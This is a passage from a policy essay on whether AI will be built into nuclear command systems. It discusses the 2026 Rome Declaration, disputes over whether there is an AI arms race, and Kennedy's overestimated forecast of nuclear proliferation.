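If everyone assumes that AI will enter the rest of the command system, governments may negotiate only about the launch decision. Most official texts fit this pattern, including the Biden-Xi statement and the 2022 American posture review. According to CNAS (2024), the review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear employment. Section 1638 limits AI efforts, which implies that there will be some. Resolution 80/23 is broader, but in it the General Assembly still left states free to install AI and asked for human oversight of whatever they install.

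An exchange in Politico, reported by Al-Sibai, illustrates this narrowing. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as he could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on "whether and how" to put AI into nuclear command. A senior official responded that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons, but did not say whether such guidance existed.

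It is much less clear that talk of inevitability led governments to focus on banning machines from launching nuclear weapons, since that ban would be the easiest thing for leaders to agree on anyway. Governments can also accept AI in command systems without limiting negotiations to such a ban. The 2022 pledge by Britain, France and the United States does not rule out AI in these systems, but its commitment to human control covers "informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as carrying it out.

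Experts may also narrow the debate. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, a study of American nuclear experts, concluded that policy initiatives tended to be "restricted to changes in speed or intensity". In the AI debate, a similar restriction would mean arguing over how fast to integrate AI without considering whether to integrate it at all.

### The Rome Declaration

The most prominent attempt to reopen the question was *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration. It came from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, another gathering of laureates, held on 14–16 July 2026 at the papal estate in Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. More than 200 people took part, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026).

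The participants wanted governments to act "while the choice remains ours". They said an automated system should never make the final decision to launch, and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They also asked for fail-safe reviews, more time for decisions and a move away from launch on warning. A year earlier in Chicago, the laureates had asked for human control and longer decision times, but not for a treaty on AI.

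Limiting the proposal to "reckless" integration makes it more realistic than a ban on all AI, which the United States would already be breaking. But it also implies that some integration is acceptable, and the declaration does not define where recklessness begins. Every government will consider its own integration careful. Negotiators would need to prohibit specific practices, such as letting one model interpret both satellite and radar data, or passing machine-written intelligence to a president without labeling it as such. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, similarly wrote that the declaration's value will depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

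The participants rejected inevitability but still described a race, writing that the world is "embarking on an equally dangerous AI race" alongside the nuclear one. They meant this as a reason to stop, but readers in a defence ministry could conclude that they need to move faster.

### Critics of the focus on machine launch

Singer thinks campaigners are focusing on the wrong problem. In his June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, he describes measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as "purely symbolic" and lists ten organisations that have funded research on the subject, including the Pentagon and the MacArthur Foundation. He would rather regulate hypersonic weapons, improve defences and teach political and military leaders what AI can and cannot do.

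He is largely right about a ban that covers only the launch decision, since most leaders would leave that decision to humans anyway. But his list of funders does not show how much money went to studying machine launch and how much to studying false warnings and bad advice, which he considers real dangers. Much of the Rome Declaration is about those dangers too. His preferred target is also doubtful. He writes that hypersonic weapons cut decision time to under ten minutes, but Tracy and Wright's modelling showed that long-range hypersonic gliders are unlikely to shorten warning much compared with existing missiles.

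### Whether there is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argues that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which rivalry drives two states to increase military spending abnormally fast. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. For AI alone to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5% to 10%, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in one year, to eight times its previous level.

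In his 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and called the rivalry an "adoption competition". He thinks American and Chinese forces will have access to similar models, and that a 6-to-12-month lead in models matters little to a military that is at least five years behind the best AI companies in using them.

Singer does see an arms race, more intense than past ones. The two men disagree partly because Scharre looks at military budgets, while Singer looks at how insecure leaders feel. Singer cites the claim in an American strategy document that AI "will decide the future" and the promise of "extraordinary measures" in a Chinese five-year plan. Military budgets also leave out most AI investment, which comes from private companies.

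Others doubt that China is racing in the sense Americans usually mean. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. That would make the story self-fulfilling, but this effect is still only a prediction.

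Scharre's correction is useful mainly because people who think they are in a race may, he worries, skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers were under pressure from a funding deadline, not a race with China, and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. A belief that rivals are about to automate could put the same pressure on the developers of nuclear warning software, who already have no real attacks to test it on.

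### Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear states

The spread of nuclear weapons offers a test of what effect warnings have. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) gives the forecast as 15 to 25 states by the 1970s. More than sixty years after Kennedy's warning, nine states have nuclear weapons.

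Kennedy had qualified his warning with "unless we are successful", and he was trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. A partial ban followed within months. President Johnson appointed a committee on proliferation in 1964, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Lavoy writes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons became a top priority under Johnson and that the pace slowed considerably as a result. On this account, Kennedy's warning helped prevent the outcome he had warned about.

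But the forecast was also too high from the start. It was based on a secret study by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973.

| State | Motivation, according to McNamara's study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | High | Tested a weapon in 1964 |
| Israel | Moderate to high | Built weapons but has never admitted it |
| West Germany | Moderate | No weapons |
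| India | Low, but depends on China | Tested a device in 1974 |
| Japan | Very low, but depends on China | No weapons |
| Sweden | Unclear | No weapons |
| Australia | Unclear | No weapons |
| South Africa | Not in the table of ratings | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |

Only China and Israel met the deadline, and they had the strongest motives. The study mostly measured which countries *could* build a bomb. In June 1963 American intelligence agencies likewise found that eight more countries had the resources, but thought that only China had probably started a weapons programme. Lavoy writes that India already had a secret programme, which the agencies missed. Still, the number of countries able to build a bomb was a poor guide to how many would do so.

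An earlier warning by Kennedy supports the same conclusion. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes him as saying that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Five had tested a weapon by then. The test ban was only a year old, so it cannot explain most of the gap between his forecast and the outcome.

American intelligence analysts reviewed the record in 1985 and found some truth in both explanations. They wrote that governments' incentives to acquire nuclear weapons "have not been as strong as once thought", and that where incentives had changed, the disadvantages had almost always grown and the expected gains had fallen. The first finding means that the forecast was wrong, and the second that policy probably helped. Nobody can say how many countries each explanation accounts for, but the weak motives in McNamara's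 table suggest that many would never have built a bomb anyway. Yet in 1982 an intelligence estimate had still treated further spread as a matter of "when rather than if".

Forecasts that states will automate nuclear launch may repeat McNamara's mistake, because most nuclear states could build such a system but few have a strong motive to. These forecasts would also be harder to discredit than Kennedy's, which people could see was not coming true because nuclear tests are difficult to hide. A launch system can stay secret for years, as Perimeter did, so governments could go on believing that their rivals had automated launch even if none had.
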